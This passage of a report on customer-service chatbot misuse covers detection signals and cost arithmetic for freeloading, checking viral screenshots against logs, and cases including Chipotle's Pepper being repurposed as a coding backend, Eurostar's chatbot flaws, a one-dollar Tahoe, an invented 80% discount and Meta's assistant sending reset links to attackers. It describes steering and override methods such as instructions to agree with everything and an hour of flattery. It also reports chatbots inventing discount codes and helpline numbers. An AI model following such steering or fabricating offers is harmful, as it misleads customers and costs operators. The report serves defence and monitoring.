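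Code in the output is easier to interpret. A program can recognise it from its punctuation and layout, however the user worded the request. Alonso complained that companies watch the questions but not the answers. Almost no honest customer of a furniture shop would trigger a check for code, but some customers of a shop that sells routers or hobby electronics need a few lines of code to get a product working. Long prose is a weaker sign, since an essay on Hamlet and a careful comparison of two washing machines may have the same length and layout. A model judge can tell them apart, but this requires a second model call.

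Software can find questions unrelated to the catalogue by converting each question and each product description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring the distance between them. This would flag the Hamlet essay, but also the weather question that Amazon invited and messages from people in distress. It would miss the robotics question if the shop sells sensors. Futurism reports that Rufus repeatedly gave people in crisis invented helpline numbers. An operator that blocked those sessions as misuse would leave those customers without help and never discover the wrong numbers.

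A user who rewords a request after a refusal, as Alonso did, may be trying to get round the rules. Users who succeed at the first attempt leave no such trace, and neither do those who start a new session for the second, unless the operator links sessions by account. Many honest customers also reword requests that the chatbot was wrong to refuse. The auditors in New York had to ask the MyCity chatbot twice before it answered their question about rubbish. An operator should therefore read the reworded requests. If most are about ordinary business, the filter is too strict.

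The last signal needs a history for each account, because a single visit is too little evidence. A person who opens the assistant 40 times in a month and never looks at a product, an order or a return is probably using it for something else. The operator should count the customer's clicks, not the links the assistant displays, since Rufus attached laptop links to its answer about processors. Someone who regularly misuses the assistant could avoid detection by occasionally clicking on a product. Some people with many sessions and no recorded clicks are using the assistant to shop, such as those saving up for a large purchase or using a screen reader that the click counter doesn't register.

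Each signal is weak on its own because honest sessions far outnumber misuse. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 daily sessions are misuse, and that a signal flags 90% of those but also 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 cases of misuse and 495 honest sessions, so about 85% of its alerts are wrong. If the operator also requires a second signal that is equally accurate and independent of the first, 81 cases of misuse and about 25 honest sessions remain flagged. Independent signals are hard to find, though. An honest answer with many tokens is also likely to be long prose, so checking for both adds little. Code in the output and no interest in any product are a better pair.

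### When the bill reveals misuse

Kale argues that misuse doesn't show up in reports of unusual costs, because the system records it as ordinary conversation. Whether he is right depends on how much misuse there is and how suddenly it starts.

Suppose a shop's assistant handles 10,000 sessions a day, each with one answer. Honest sessions average 250 tokens and misuse sessions average 2,000. If a share s of the sessions are misuse, the daily token total rises by a fraction s × (2,000 − 250) / 250, or 7s. If 0.2% of honest sessions exceed 1,500 tokens, a normal day has 20 long sessions.

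| Share of sessions that are misuse | Rise in daily tokens | Misuse as a share of all tokens | Sessions over 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 30 |
| 1% | 7% | 7.5% | 120 |
| 5% | 35% | 30% | 520 |
| 8% | 56% | 41% | 820 |

Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound estimated for CIO.com that if 5–8% of traffic is off-purpose or complex, it can account for a quarter or more of the spending. The table's figures are consistent with this estimate, but neither he nor Kale, who also uses 5% as an example, cites a measurement of how common misuse is.

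Suppose the shop's daily total normally varies with a standard deviation of 10%, and an alarm goes off at three standard deviations. On a typical day, the total would have to rise by 30% to trigger the alarm, which would take a misuse share of about 4.3%. If a viral post pushed the share to 5% overnight, the shop would probably notice. At 1%, the rise would be well within normal variation. The count of long sessions is far more sensitive. It normally averages 20 a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a count of 34 would set off an alarm. On a typical day, 14 misuse sessions would be enough to reach that.

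Misuse that grows slowly is harder to see in the total number of tokens. If it rises from nothing to 5% of sessions over six months, the total grows by about 1.2% a week, which could also happen if the shop were gaining customers. But the average also rises, from 250 to about 340 tokens per session, and more customers alone wouldn't cause that. A new model that writes longer answers could raise the average by just as much, but it would also raise the median session length, which hardly moves when only 5% of sessions are very long.

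The rise in cost may be smaller than the table shows. Kale's figures appear to count only the conversation, but the operator also pays for the system prompt and retrieved passages that the model reads each time. Suppose these add 3,000 tokens, each priced at a fifth of a conversation token. An honest session then costs as much as 850 conversation tokens, and a session of misuse as much as 2,600. The multiplier falls from eight to about three, and misuse in 5% of sessions raises the bill by 10%, too little to trigger the daily alarm.

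Some operators would see no change in their bill. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner points out that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models, so they would have to count tokens instead of money. A total is useful only if somebody looks at it. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an internal Amazon coding project, unrelated to Rufus, whose $1.8 million in charges for Claude went unnoticed for nearly five months.

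### Caps, limits and logins

If an operator capped answers at 500 tokens, misuse in 5% of sessions would raise the shop's total token use by 5% instead of 35%. But a determined user could still get a full 2,000-token program by asking for it in four parts. The cap would also cut off the restaurant customer's menu halfway through. At least 20 honest customers a day would get incomplete answers, and some would ask again, which would use up part of the saving.

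Rate limits restrict how much one person can use over time. tianpan.co's *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (2026) recommends a "token bucket" with a daily cost ceiling for each account. The bucket is an allowance that refills steadily, and each answer draws on it. Suppose it holds 5,000 tokens and refills by 500 an hour, with a ceiling of 10,000 a day. The restaurant customer can get a 4,000-token answer at once. Someone who wants programs of 2,000 tokens each gets two immediately, waits about two hours for the third, and has to stop for the day after the fifth. The limit therefore does little to prevent casual misuse, but it caps what one account can cost. It may also interrupt an honest customer with a complicated order, or a family that shares one account, so a message offering a human agent would be better than an error.

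Limits of this kind need a login, since an anonymous user can reset them by clearing the browser's data. A login also lets the operator link sessions, which several of the signals depend on. However, it doesn't show what a user intends, and a user can often open a second account. Requiring a login is a small burden for Amazon because its customers need an account to buy anything. But a support bot that requires one cannot help customers who are locked out of their accounts, and a small shop may lose visitors who only wanted to know its opening hours.

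Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester would prevent such use by replacing the general model with a small one for a single subject. A model that has never learned to program can't write code for users. She concedes that running such a model privately is the most expensive option, and it would also handle unusual customer questions poorly. According to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Unhelpful AI Shopping Assistant*, restrictions had already made Rufus less useful, leaving it "too careful and restricted" in recommending products.

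### The case for ignoring it

Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubts that many people will bother with a shop's chatbot when they can use ChatGPT for free. Kale replies that free assistants limit complex requests, while many customer service bots don't. Both may be right, since a bot with no limit would mainly attract the few people who have used up their free allowance elsewhere. *This problem might not need a solution* goes further, arguing that a few stray requests for code or recipes are worth tolerating to have a chatbot that can answer difficult questions and win customers.

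The arithmetic often supports this view. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the 500 misusing sessions in the example cost the shop $15 a day, or about $5,500 a year. A filter that stopped all of them but also wrongly refused 1% of the 9,500 honest sessions would turn away 95 customers a day. If one in 50 of those customers would otherwise have made a purchase that earned the shop $20, the filter would save $15 a day but lose $38 in profit, so the shop would do better to tolerate the misuse.

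The amounts are larger for Amazon, but the conclusion is similar. A million coding requests a day would cost about $11 million a year at the same price. Fortune (2025) reports Amazon's estimate that Rufus would add $10 billion in annual sales, which would yield $200 million in profit even at a 2% margin.

This calculation covers only the cost of tokens. St-Maurice doubts that freeloading is common but still sees it as a sign of a larger problem, because an attacker who gets code will ask "what else are they willing to do for me?" Lasso's test of Rufus and a similar case in 404 Media's *Amazon's Hidden Chatbot Recommends Nazi Books and Lies About Amazon Working Conditions* give some support to that worry. In the 404 Media case, an Amazon chatbot for searching customer reviews wrote a job application with invented experience, which is mostly harmless, but it also recommended racist books. Alonso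 warned that criminals may want such chatbots as free tools, and that a chatbot with access to company documents or email could help them reach those too.

A shopping chatbot that writes programs for users may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, because developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests whatever the system prompt contains. But once users have got the model to ignore its instruction to stick to shopping, the operator should assume they can also get it to ignore any other rule that exists only in the system prompt, such as who may receive a refund. The operator can tolerate requests for recipes and programs, with a daily limit on each account, while it moves those rules into software that the conversation cannot change.

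## Chipotle, McDonald's and Eurostar: checking outside reports of misuse

Operators often learn about steering or a security flaw from a stranger, who may post a screenshot or write to the company. Some of these reports are true and others are jokes. An operator that misjudges one may leave a real problem in place or look for a fault that doesn't exist.

### Chipotle: two accounts of one chatbot

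The restaurant chain Chipotle launched its chatbot, Pepper, in 2020 to take orders through Facebook Messenger. In March 2026, viral posts appeared to show Pepper writing computer code. Chipotle's communications manager, Sally Evans, told CIO.com that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". According to *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, she did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use or why the company thought the image was fake. The post's apparent author did not reply to CIO.com.

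In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* gave a very different account. It reported that a developer, Maksim Soltan, had worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its servers and built a program that used the same connection. Rob Dezendorf then added the connection to OpenCode, a free programming tool, and called the result ChipotlAI Max. Its users could send coding requests to Pepper without opening Chipotle's website.

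| Question | Chipotle, by 9 April | Gizmodo, in June |
|---|---|---|
| Could Pepper write code? | No | Yes, since March |
| What does it run on? | Not generative AI | Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft |
| Were the posts genuine? | The viral one was doctored | Treats the discovery as real and does not mention the denial |
| What supports the account? | No evidence given | An interview with Dezendorf, the developers' published projects and Chipotle's later change to the connection |

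The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The viral image could be fake even if Pepper could write code. Chipotle or its supplier could also have added a language model after Evans replied, though Gizmodo dates the coding answers to March.

*ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's own page, which describes Pepper as running on Amelia, "not Claude, not GPT". The name Amelia doesn't show whether Pepper used a language model. A system that only matches questions to prepared answers can't write a new program, but a conversation system can pass questions it doesn't recognise to a language model. *Chipotle Tests AI Kitchen Assistant, Chippy* (2022) says that Pepper used artificial intelligence and let customers type their own questions, but chatbots could do that long before they used large language models, so this older description doesn't show it either.

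Pepper probably did write code by June, since a coding tool built on it would otherwise have been useless and Chipotle would have had less reason to act. But Gizmodo does not report testing Pepper itself, and a company might close an unprotected connection whatever its chatbot can do. The project's popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub is also weak evidence, because users can give a project a star to show they like it without running it. Latent Space's *Chipotlai Max* recorded 63 stars around 2 June, and Gizmodo counted 824 within days.

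Chipotle could settle the matter by searching Pepper's answers from March for code and asking its supplier whether Amelia called a language model. Before Chipotle closed the connection, a journalist could also have checked from outside by asking Pepper for a short program containing a number chosen at random on the spot. If several people had done this on their own computers and got the right number each time, a faked image could not have explained the result. Now only records made at the time can show what Pepper did.

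### McDonald's: many posts with one image

In April 2026, similar posts claimed that McDonald's customer service assistant would correct Python code, and one of them told readers to stop paying for Claude. The magazine Fast Company found that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the misuse, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent.

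A thousand copies of an image are evidence of at most one chatbot answer. The ten Markup reporters each asked New York's chatbot about vouchers and got ten answers between them, so their report was much stronger evidence. Summaries can hide this difference. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrote that the McDonald's assistant had drawn 1.6 million views after users tested it, which could suggest that many people had got the same result.

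The denial is also hard to assess because the source did not explain what the investigators searched. Still, McDonald's has a better case than Chipotle, because Fast Company describes no working tool built on the McDonald's assistant, and the company's reported conclusion is at least based on an investigation.

### How to check a screenshot

Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take a screenshot or screen recording. Neither will show signs of editing, because the page changed before the capture. An operator should therefore compare the screenshot or recording with its own records instead of inspecting it for edits.

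The operator should ask the reporter for the time and time zone, the page or app, the full conversation and any session number. If the reporter doesn't reply, the operator can assume the conversation took place no later than the earliest post about it. The operator can then search its logged answers, across every channel, for a distinctive sentence from the screenshot. A match confirms that the chatbot gave the answer, and the session shows what the user typed before it.

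If the search finds nothing, the operator can put the question in the screenshot to the chatbot. If the response matches, the chatbot is capable of the reported behavior. Failing to reproduce the response proves even less than it would for a logged complaint, because the screenshot may leave out earlier messages.

The operator should also check whether the system shown in the picture could have produced the answer. As with Pepper, this may depend on whether a language model is involved. To rule one out, engineers need to trace a message through every part of the system, including the supplier's. A press officer who relies on an old product description may deny an answer that a recent update made possible. A wrong name, or an answer longer than the software allows, also points to a fake.

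### What missing logs cost

A failed search is useful only if the logs cover nearly all sessions. Suppose the operator thinks a screenshot has a probability g of being genuine, its logs contain a share c of all sessions, and the search never misses a logged answer. If it finds no match, the probability that the screenshot is genuine falls to

g(1 − c) / (1 − gc).

| Share of sessions in the logs | Chance that the screenshot is genuine if it was 50% before the search | If it was 90% |
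|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 8% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| None | 50% | 90% |

An operator with 99% of sessions on record can deny most false claims with some confidence, but one with 60% can't deny a claim that looked likely in the first place. If the claim is true, missing logs may also prevent the operator from confirming it, finding out how the user did it or counting how many others did the same.

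Privacy rules often require operators to delete transcripts after a few weeks, but a screenshot may surface months later. An operator can keep a fingerprint of each sentence the chatbot sends, which is a short code computed from the sentence with a secret key. The same sentence always produces the same code, so the operator can still check whether the chatbot ever sent the words in a screenshot after deleting the transcript. The method fails if the reporter has misquoted a word, and common sentences such as "How can I help?" match thousands of sessions. Fingerprints may still count as personal data, so they need a deletion date too.

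### When a program replaces the chat window

Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) explains that Eurostar's chat window was a simple program that ran on a web page and sent messages to a language model through an API. Many other chatbots work this way. If the server accepts correctly formatted messages from any program, somebody can replace the window with their own program, as Soltan did with Pepper.

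Such a program leaves different traces from a person typing on the page. The simplest is the client type, a label that browsers and other programs send with each request. If the developer was careless, the label may name a programming library. But the sender chooses the label, so a program can use the same one as an ordinary browser.

Timing is harder to fake, because the program would have to slow down. At 240 words a minute, a customer needs 75 seconds to read a 300-word answer. A coding tool may run the code it receives and send back the error message within two seconds. An operator can look for sessions in which several long answers each get a reply that fast. The operator should exclude taps on suggested replies, because customers often tap them without reading the whole answer. This check misses people who read each answer in the coding tool before continuing, and programs that wait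 on purpose.

High volume can also reveal that a program is sending the requests. If 50 people each send 200 requests a day through the same tool, the chatbot gets 10,000 extra requests a day. The operator could limit requests from each internet address, but this may block ordinary customers in an office or on a mobile network that shares one address, and miss a tool whose users are spread over many. A search for identical opening messages could still find the tool, because coding tools often begin every session with the same long block of instructions.

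A customer on the website normally loads a page before writing to the chatbot, whereas a program can contact the server directly. The operator should look for page loads in the web server's own records, because many visitors block the scripts that count visits. Honest customers who reach a chatbot through Messenger, as Pepper's first users did, leave no page loads in these records because they never visit the company's site. A program can also leave the same record as a customer by opening the page first or controlling a real browser.

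None of these signals shows what the program is for. It may be a customer's own AI assistant checking an order, or one of the operator's live tests, which also send messages at regular times without visiting a page. So the operator needs to combine the traffic signals with the content of the messages. If Chipotle's records from late May contain Python requests from sessions with no page visit and replies within seconds, they would strongly support Gizmodo's account.

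Legal action is an uncertain remedy. Lawyers told Gizmodo that using a free public chatbot in this way was very unlikely to break US anti-hacking law. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, which restrict changing its services beyond what their "intended purpose" requires, but Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, said that damages would be hard to quantify. She thought Dezendorf took a greater risk by inviting others to do the same with chatbots at Home Depot, Sephora and other companies, because the invitation could help prove intent. Those companies had reason to check their own traffic as soon as the project appeared.

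### Eurostar: a true report that went unanswered

Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in Eurostar's chatbot in 2025. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his account. Broadly, the server relied on information from the user's browser without checking it properly, and the chat window displayed the model's output without making it safe. Donald got past the chatbot's filters and read its system prompt.

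One weakness could also undermine the records an operator uses to check screenshots. The browser sent the whole conversation back with every new message, but the server checked only the latest one, so a user could alter anything earlier in the conversation. An operator that logs conversations as the browser sends them may record answers its chatbot never gave. It should log each answer when its own server sends it.

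Pen Test Partners wrote to Eurostar's published address for security reports on 11 June and 18 June but got no answer. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* dates the firm's first contact with Eurostar's head of security, through LinkedIn, to 7 July. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, he told the firm to use the reporting programme, though it had already done so. Weeks later Eurostar had no record of the report, which Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* attributes to Eurostar's move to a new reporting system in the meantime. When the firm's managing partner, Ken Munro, asked the head of security to confirm that the reports had arrived, he replied that some people would see this as blackmail. Donald objected that blackmail requires a threat and that nobody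 had made one.

SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged it had overlooked the first email. Yet Eurostar told City AM that any issues found in early testing "were addressed promptly". It's also unclear whether Eurostar fixed everything. Willing writes that the testing firm confirmed the fixes before publishing its findings, but quotes Donald as still not knowing whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws* mentions patches for only some of the issues.

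The flaws did little harm. Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, argues in *Eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities, because Donald had not shown that he could read another customer's data, change a booking or run code in somebody else's browser. mldangelo accepts, however, that the unsafe display of answers needed fixing. Donald, too, wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious", and worried mainly about what would happen once the chatbot could handle personal data. On either view, Eurostar could have fixed the flaws as part of its normal work, as long as it finished before connecting the chatbot to bookings. But somebody at Eurostar had to read the report before the company could judge how serious they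 were.

### A channel for outside reports

An operator can check that its reporting address works by sending it a test report every month and after any change of supplier or form. Old addresses should forward to the new one, and open reports should be transferred too. If Eurostar had replied quickly with a case number, Pen Test Partners would have known in June that its email had arrived, and Munro would have had no reason to go to LinkedIn.

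The report also has to reach somebody who understands the chatbot. Petridou, writing on RIPE Labs, a site about internet infrastructure, describes an outside report submitted through a general bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for the flaws they find. The technical details passed through several stages before they reached the right team, which delayed the assessment and the researcher's payment.

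The security firm MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets a guideline of 90 days for a repair, and allows longer if the company sends regular updates. Counted from Pen Test Partners' first email to Eurostar, the 90 days would have ended on 9 September. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December, 194 days after that email.

The researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bounties by testing customer service chatbots over a few weekends (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*). Bounties can also attract weak or invented reports, so the operator should check each claim before paying.

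When the check is complete, the operator should tell the reporter what it found and what it changed. If the claim came from a viral post whose author doesn't reply, the operator can publish its answer instead, including which dates and channels it searched, what share of sessions its logs cover, and whether any part of the chatbot uses a language model. Chipotle's denial addressed only the language model question, and Gizmodo's report later cast doubt on that answer.

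## Invented discounts and hijacked Instagram accounts: steering that has effects outside the chat

When a user gets Python code out of a restaurant's chatbot, the operator pays for some extra tokens. The damage can be much larger when a chatbot promises a customer money, or when it can change an order or a password. Filters that only read the conversation protect poorly against this, because harmful requests often sound like ordinary customer service.

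### From a one-dollar car to 80% off

In December 2023 a user of the chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. The user then offered one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) describes this as tricking the bot into selling the car, but the user received only a written reply. The trick was easy to spot because the first message openly gave the chatbot new instructions.

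A customer of a small British online shop apparently got further without any such message. Someone claiming to own the shop told the story on a Reddit legal advice forum on 6 February 2026. It is unverified, because the poster is anonymous and the later reports name neither the shop nor the customer.

The shop's chatbot helped customers navigate the site and could take down orders and contact details, according to the owner, quoted in dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. It had no authority to give discounts. The Russian news site Championat reports that the chatbot had worked well for more than six months when one customer spent an hour talking to it. The customer asked it to show its skill with percentages, moved on to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot then invented a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. The customer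 placed an order of about £8,000, on which the discount would have cost the shop £6,400.

The order system rejected the code. According to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, the customer then paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue. Hinojosa argues that a business should be bound by what its chatbot promises, because customers can't tell which promises it has authorised. This customer is a poor example because the order system rejected the code before they paid anything, which makes it hard for them to claim, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, that they reasonably relied on the chatbot.

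A chatbot can also make a costly promise without any persuasion. Zack Giacomelli asked the dealership BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his 2021 car, and its online representative, "Quinn", offered $27,162.79, enough to cover what he still owed. When he asked for $28,000, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to messages he showed the broadcaster CBC and which the car site The Autopian describes. A filter for manipulation would have found nothing wrong with his question. If nobody at the dealership had approved the figure, a check on the price in the answer would have been more useful.

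### Checking the whole session

Six months without a failure were weak evidence that the British chatbot was safe. At 20 sessions a day, it would have handled about 3,600, so the rule of three puts its failure probability in ordinary sessions below one in 1,200. But perhaps none of those customers had bargained with it for an hour. If so, the owner had no evidence of how often it would fail when someone did.

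Replaying the customer's messages would not measure this well either, because the chatbot's replies would differ from the original ones and the customer's next message might no longer fit. A second language model could play the customer instead, with instructions to praise the chatbot's arithmetic and keep asking for more. If three out of ten such conversations ended in an invented discount code, the owner would know the trick was repeatable.

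Filters that check each message separately miss this kind of steering because no single message is suspicious. Asking for 25% of £8,000 is arithmetic, asking for the price after a discount is normal in a shop, and many honest customers say thank you. A filter that checks the whole session can look for a pattern across the messages.

One sign of steering is a growing distance from the opening request, which can be measured with the same numerical representations of meaning that can compare questions with a catalogue. Suppose 0 means the same subject and 1 an unrelated one, and each message moves 0.08 further from the first. A filter that only detects jumps of 0.4 between neighbouring messages would miss this, but the distance from the opening request reaches 0.4 after five steps. However, honest customers also change the subject, for example from a late delivery to a return, and a customer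 who opens by asking for a discount can haggle for an hour without moving far from that request. Distance is therefore only useful in combination with other signs.

Rising concessions are a more specific sign of steering, because an honest complaint may well end in one concession but seldom produces a series of increasingly large ones. Software can record the most generous discount, refund or waived fee the chatbot has offered so far in the session. In the British case, this maximum would have gone from nothing to 25% and then to 80%.

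A model judge can also score every customer message for flattery and bargaining, and the operator can add up the scores as the cumulative-sum chart does with daily errors. For example, ordinary messages might average 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, and a filter might block any single message that scores 7. A customer whose messages each score 3 would never trigger the filter. But if the software subtracts 2 from every score before adding it, this customer's total rises by 1 per message and reaches an alarm level of 8 at the eighth message. At one message every two minutes, the alarm comes after about a quarter of an hour.

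The judge reads text that the customer wrote, so the customer may be able to manipulate it in the same way as the chatbot. A program that only extracts percentages from the chatbot's answers does not have this weakness. There will also be false alarms, because a customer with a broken sofa has good reason to bargain. The alarm should therefore pass the conversation to a person instead of ending it.

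A simpler check would have been enough for the British shop. Its chatbot had no discounts to give, so a program could have withheld any answer that contained a discount code. Session checks are more useful when a chatbot may offer, say, 10% off to an unhappy customer. An early offer can then be legitimate, and the warning sign is that the customer keeps pressing for more.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

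In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, introduced an AI support assistant. Users locked out of their accounts had long complained that they could not reach a human. Meta aimed for the assistant to "resolve account issues from start to finish", according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Meta said at the launch it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems.

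Attackers used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the fault. Locked-out users could ask the assistant to email them a password reset link, but a bug in a separate part of the code stopped the software from checking that the email address belonged to the account. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

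The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. That may be slightly too high, because Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state was an upper bound and that some of the logins may have come from the real owners. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000, of which 20,000 were breached. More than 3,500 accounts had their usernames changed. Short usernames fetch high prices, and the hackers claimed the ones they took were worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

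The Maine notice dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Isaac and Tan date the hackers' discovery of the bug to May, which can't be right if the first break-in was in April. On 31 May, instructions for the attack began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. That weekend, pro-Iranian messages appeared on the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and on the account of a senior US Space Force official. Meta disputes that attackers used the assistant to take the Obama account. It has not explained how it noticed the fault, but the timing suggests that public posts and complaints played a part.

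Meta switched off the tool on the day it found the fault. It cancelled the reset links, made users of potentially affected accounts prove their identity before logging in, and promised to repair the ownership check before bringing the tool back. It also began to review similar recovery systems. The internal documents suggest that Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other products running.

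On 1 June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing access, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. These reports don't prove that the fix had failed, because attackers may have taken the accounts earlier, and Meta's new identity check would have temporarily locked out some owners. People selling stolen usernames also had a reason to exaggerate. Meta could find out whether the fix worked by checking its records for any reset link sent to an unregistered address after the shutdown.

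### Who or what was at fault

Stone said that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself" but to checks in Meta's internal systems. Experts who spoke to Reuters called it prompt injection, in which attackers write messages that get a chatbot to break its rules. By Meta's explanation, the attackers needed little manipulation, because sending reset links was the chatbot's job. This was still steering, because they used a tool meant to help account owners against those owners.

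The disagreement makes little difference to the repair, because under either explanation the software should have refused the reset regardless of what the chatbot requested. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that "the model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls", which also fits Meta's explanation. Filtering the conversation would have helped little, because a thief and a locked-out owner can type exactly the same words.

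The security writer Bruce Schneier is more pessimistic. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class". He concluded that language model chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this work. He is right about ways of persuading a model, because nobody can list them all in advance. But a working ownership check would stop every attack that depends on sending the link to a stranger's address, including those nobody has thought of yet. Two-factor authentication already worked like this, and the hackers said their method failed against accounts that used it.

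### Rules that always hold

John Dubois of the consulting firm EY told the trade publication Customer Experience Dive that the risks "multiply" when a chatbot starts to act rather than only respond. Richard Lichtenstein of Bain & Company described a dangerous combination of untrusted messages, access to internal information and the ability to act outside the chat. An operator can't control what customers write, so it has to limit what the chatbot can see and do.

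It can do this with rules that software enforces before the model's request is carried out. In Meta's case, the model would output a request to send a reset link for a certain account to a certain address. The software would look up the addresses registered to that account, find no match, refuse the request and record the attempt. The model would receive only a notice of the refusal, which it could pass on to the user.

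| Rule | What the software compares | What repeated blocks may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Every discount code exists | Codes in the answer with codes in the order system | Bargaining customers, a model that makes codes up, or a genuine code that nobody has entered yet |
| Only the verified owner can change an account | The account in the request with the account the customer has proved to own | Attempted takeovers, or owners who have forgotten which address they registered |
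| Messages go only to the customer in the session | The recipient with the contact details on that customer's account | Attempts to send spam, or a customer who wants a receipt sent to a relative |

The rules fail if the conversation can change either of the values they compare. If the model's request includes a field for "identity verified" and the software accepts it without checking, a user can pass the check by convincing the model to fill it in. The software should take the customer's identity from the login record instead. Engineers can also keep the model from choosing the address at all, by building a reset tool that accepts only an account name and always sends the message to the address on file.

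Strict rules prevent some owners from recovering their accounts because they have also lost access to their old email address. These owners may need help the most. An operator can offer them a slower route, such as an identity check by a member of staff, or a waiting period during which a warning is sent to the old address. Meta built its assistant partly to spare people such delays. It told the New York Times that its AI agents had increased by 30% the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts last year.

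A rule can also have bugs, as Meta's did, so the operator needs a second check that shares no code with the first. Every night, a separate program could list all completed resets whose link went to an address that wasn't on the account beforehand. This list should always be empty, whereas some bad answers are expected, so the operator can act on a single case without setting control limits. The 20,225 takeovers over 44 days averaged about 460 a day. They were probably spread unevenly, but even a handful on 17 April would have been enough for the program to report the problem after the first night.

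After every change to the tool, engineers should also try the forbidden action with test accounts and confirm that the software blocks it. The law firm Cooley (2026) recommends extensive testing whenever a company changes an AI agent, along with regular human review. It also warns companies that rent AI tools not to assume that the supplier has built in compliance.

### Blocked actions as a signal

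Blocking an action protects one customer, and counting blocked actions can also help the operator detect a wider attack. As a hypothetical baseline, 200 people a day might ask for a reset link to be sent to an address that isn't on file, mostly because they have forgotten which one they registered. Random variation would rarely take the count above about 242, which is three standard deviations (of about 14 each) above the average. If Meta's check had worked, 460 attacks a day would have raised the count to about 660, and the operator would have known about the attack on the first day, without losing an account.

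The pattern of blocked attempts helps distinguish a forgetful owner, who usually tries several addresses for one account, from a thief collecting usernames, who tries many accounts. An operator that blocks attempts but never reads the log protects its customers for now, but lets attackers keep looking for a gap as long as they like.

When software blocks an invented discount code, somebody should read the session to see whether the customer steered the chatbot into inventing it. If the customer only asked politely whether there was a sale, the chatbot would probably invent a code for the next customer too, and the operator has found a systematic fault in its answers. If the customer bargained for an hour, the session belongs with the cases of steering. The British order system rejected the false code, but the customer got round the rejection by writing to a human in the comments. If the system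 had sent the owner an alert with a link to the conversation when it rejected the code, the owner would have understood the strange order before anyone had to argue about it.

### When successful steering proves a fault

Repeated runs can measure how likely a chatbot is to give a bad answer, such as the promise of a one-dollar Tahoe. Authorisation is different because software should refuse a forbidden action every time, so even one success in 10,000 attempts means the rule has a gap.

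A thief may have hijacked a single account by stealing the owner's phone or guessing a password, in which case the checks worked as designed but on false evidence. The operator should therefore look at the log of the action. If the ownership check didn't run, or the change went ahead after the check failed, one case is enough to establish a systematic fault. If the log is incomplete, or the check passed for no obvious reason, the operator should look for the same change on other accounts. Once two or three unconnected users have obtained it, a gap in the authorisation is a much better explanation than several stolen phones, and the operator should disable the action while it investigates.

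Attackers who follow the same instructions are not independent of each other, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, because each Instagram takeover was a separate event in Meta's records, unlike the McDonald's posts that all shared one screenshot. When strangers follow the same steps on different accounts and get the same result, they are in effect reproducing the failure for the operator.

Banning those users, or teaching the chatbot to refuse their phrases, would leave the gap open to anyone with a new phrase. The number of successes is more useful for deciding how fast to act. The British shop could keep its chatbot online while it added a check for codes, because one customer had needed an hour to get a discount that the checkout then refused, but a tool that gives strangers working reset links has to go offline the same day.

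## OffTopicEval: measuring before launch how easily a chatbot leaves its role

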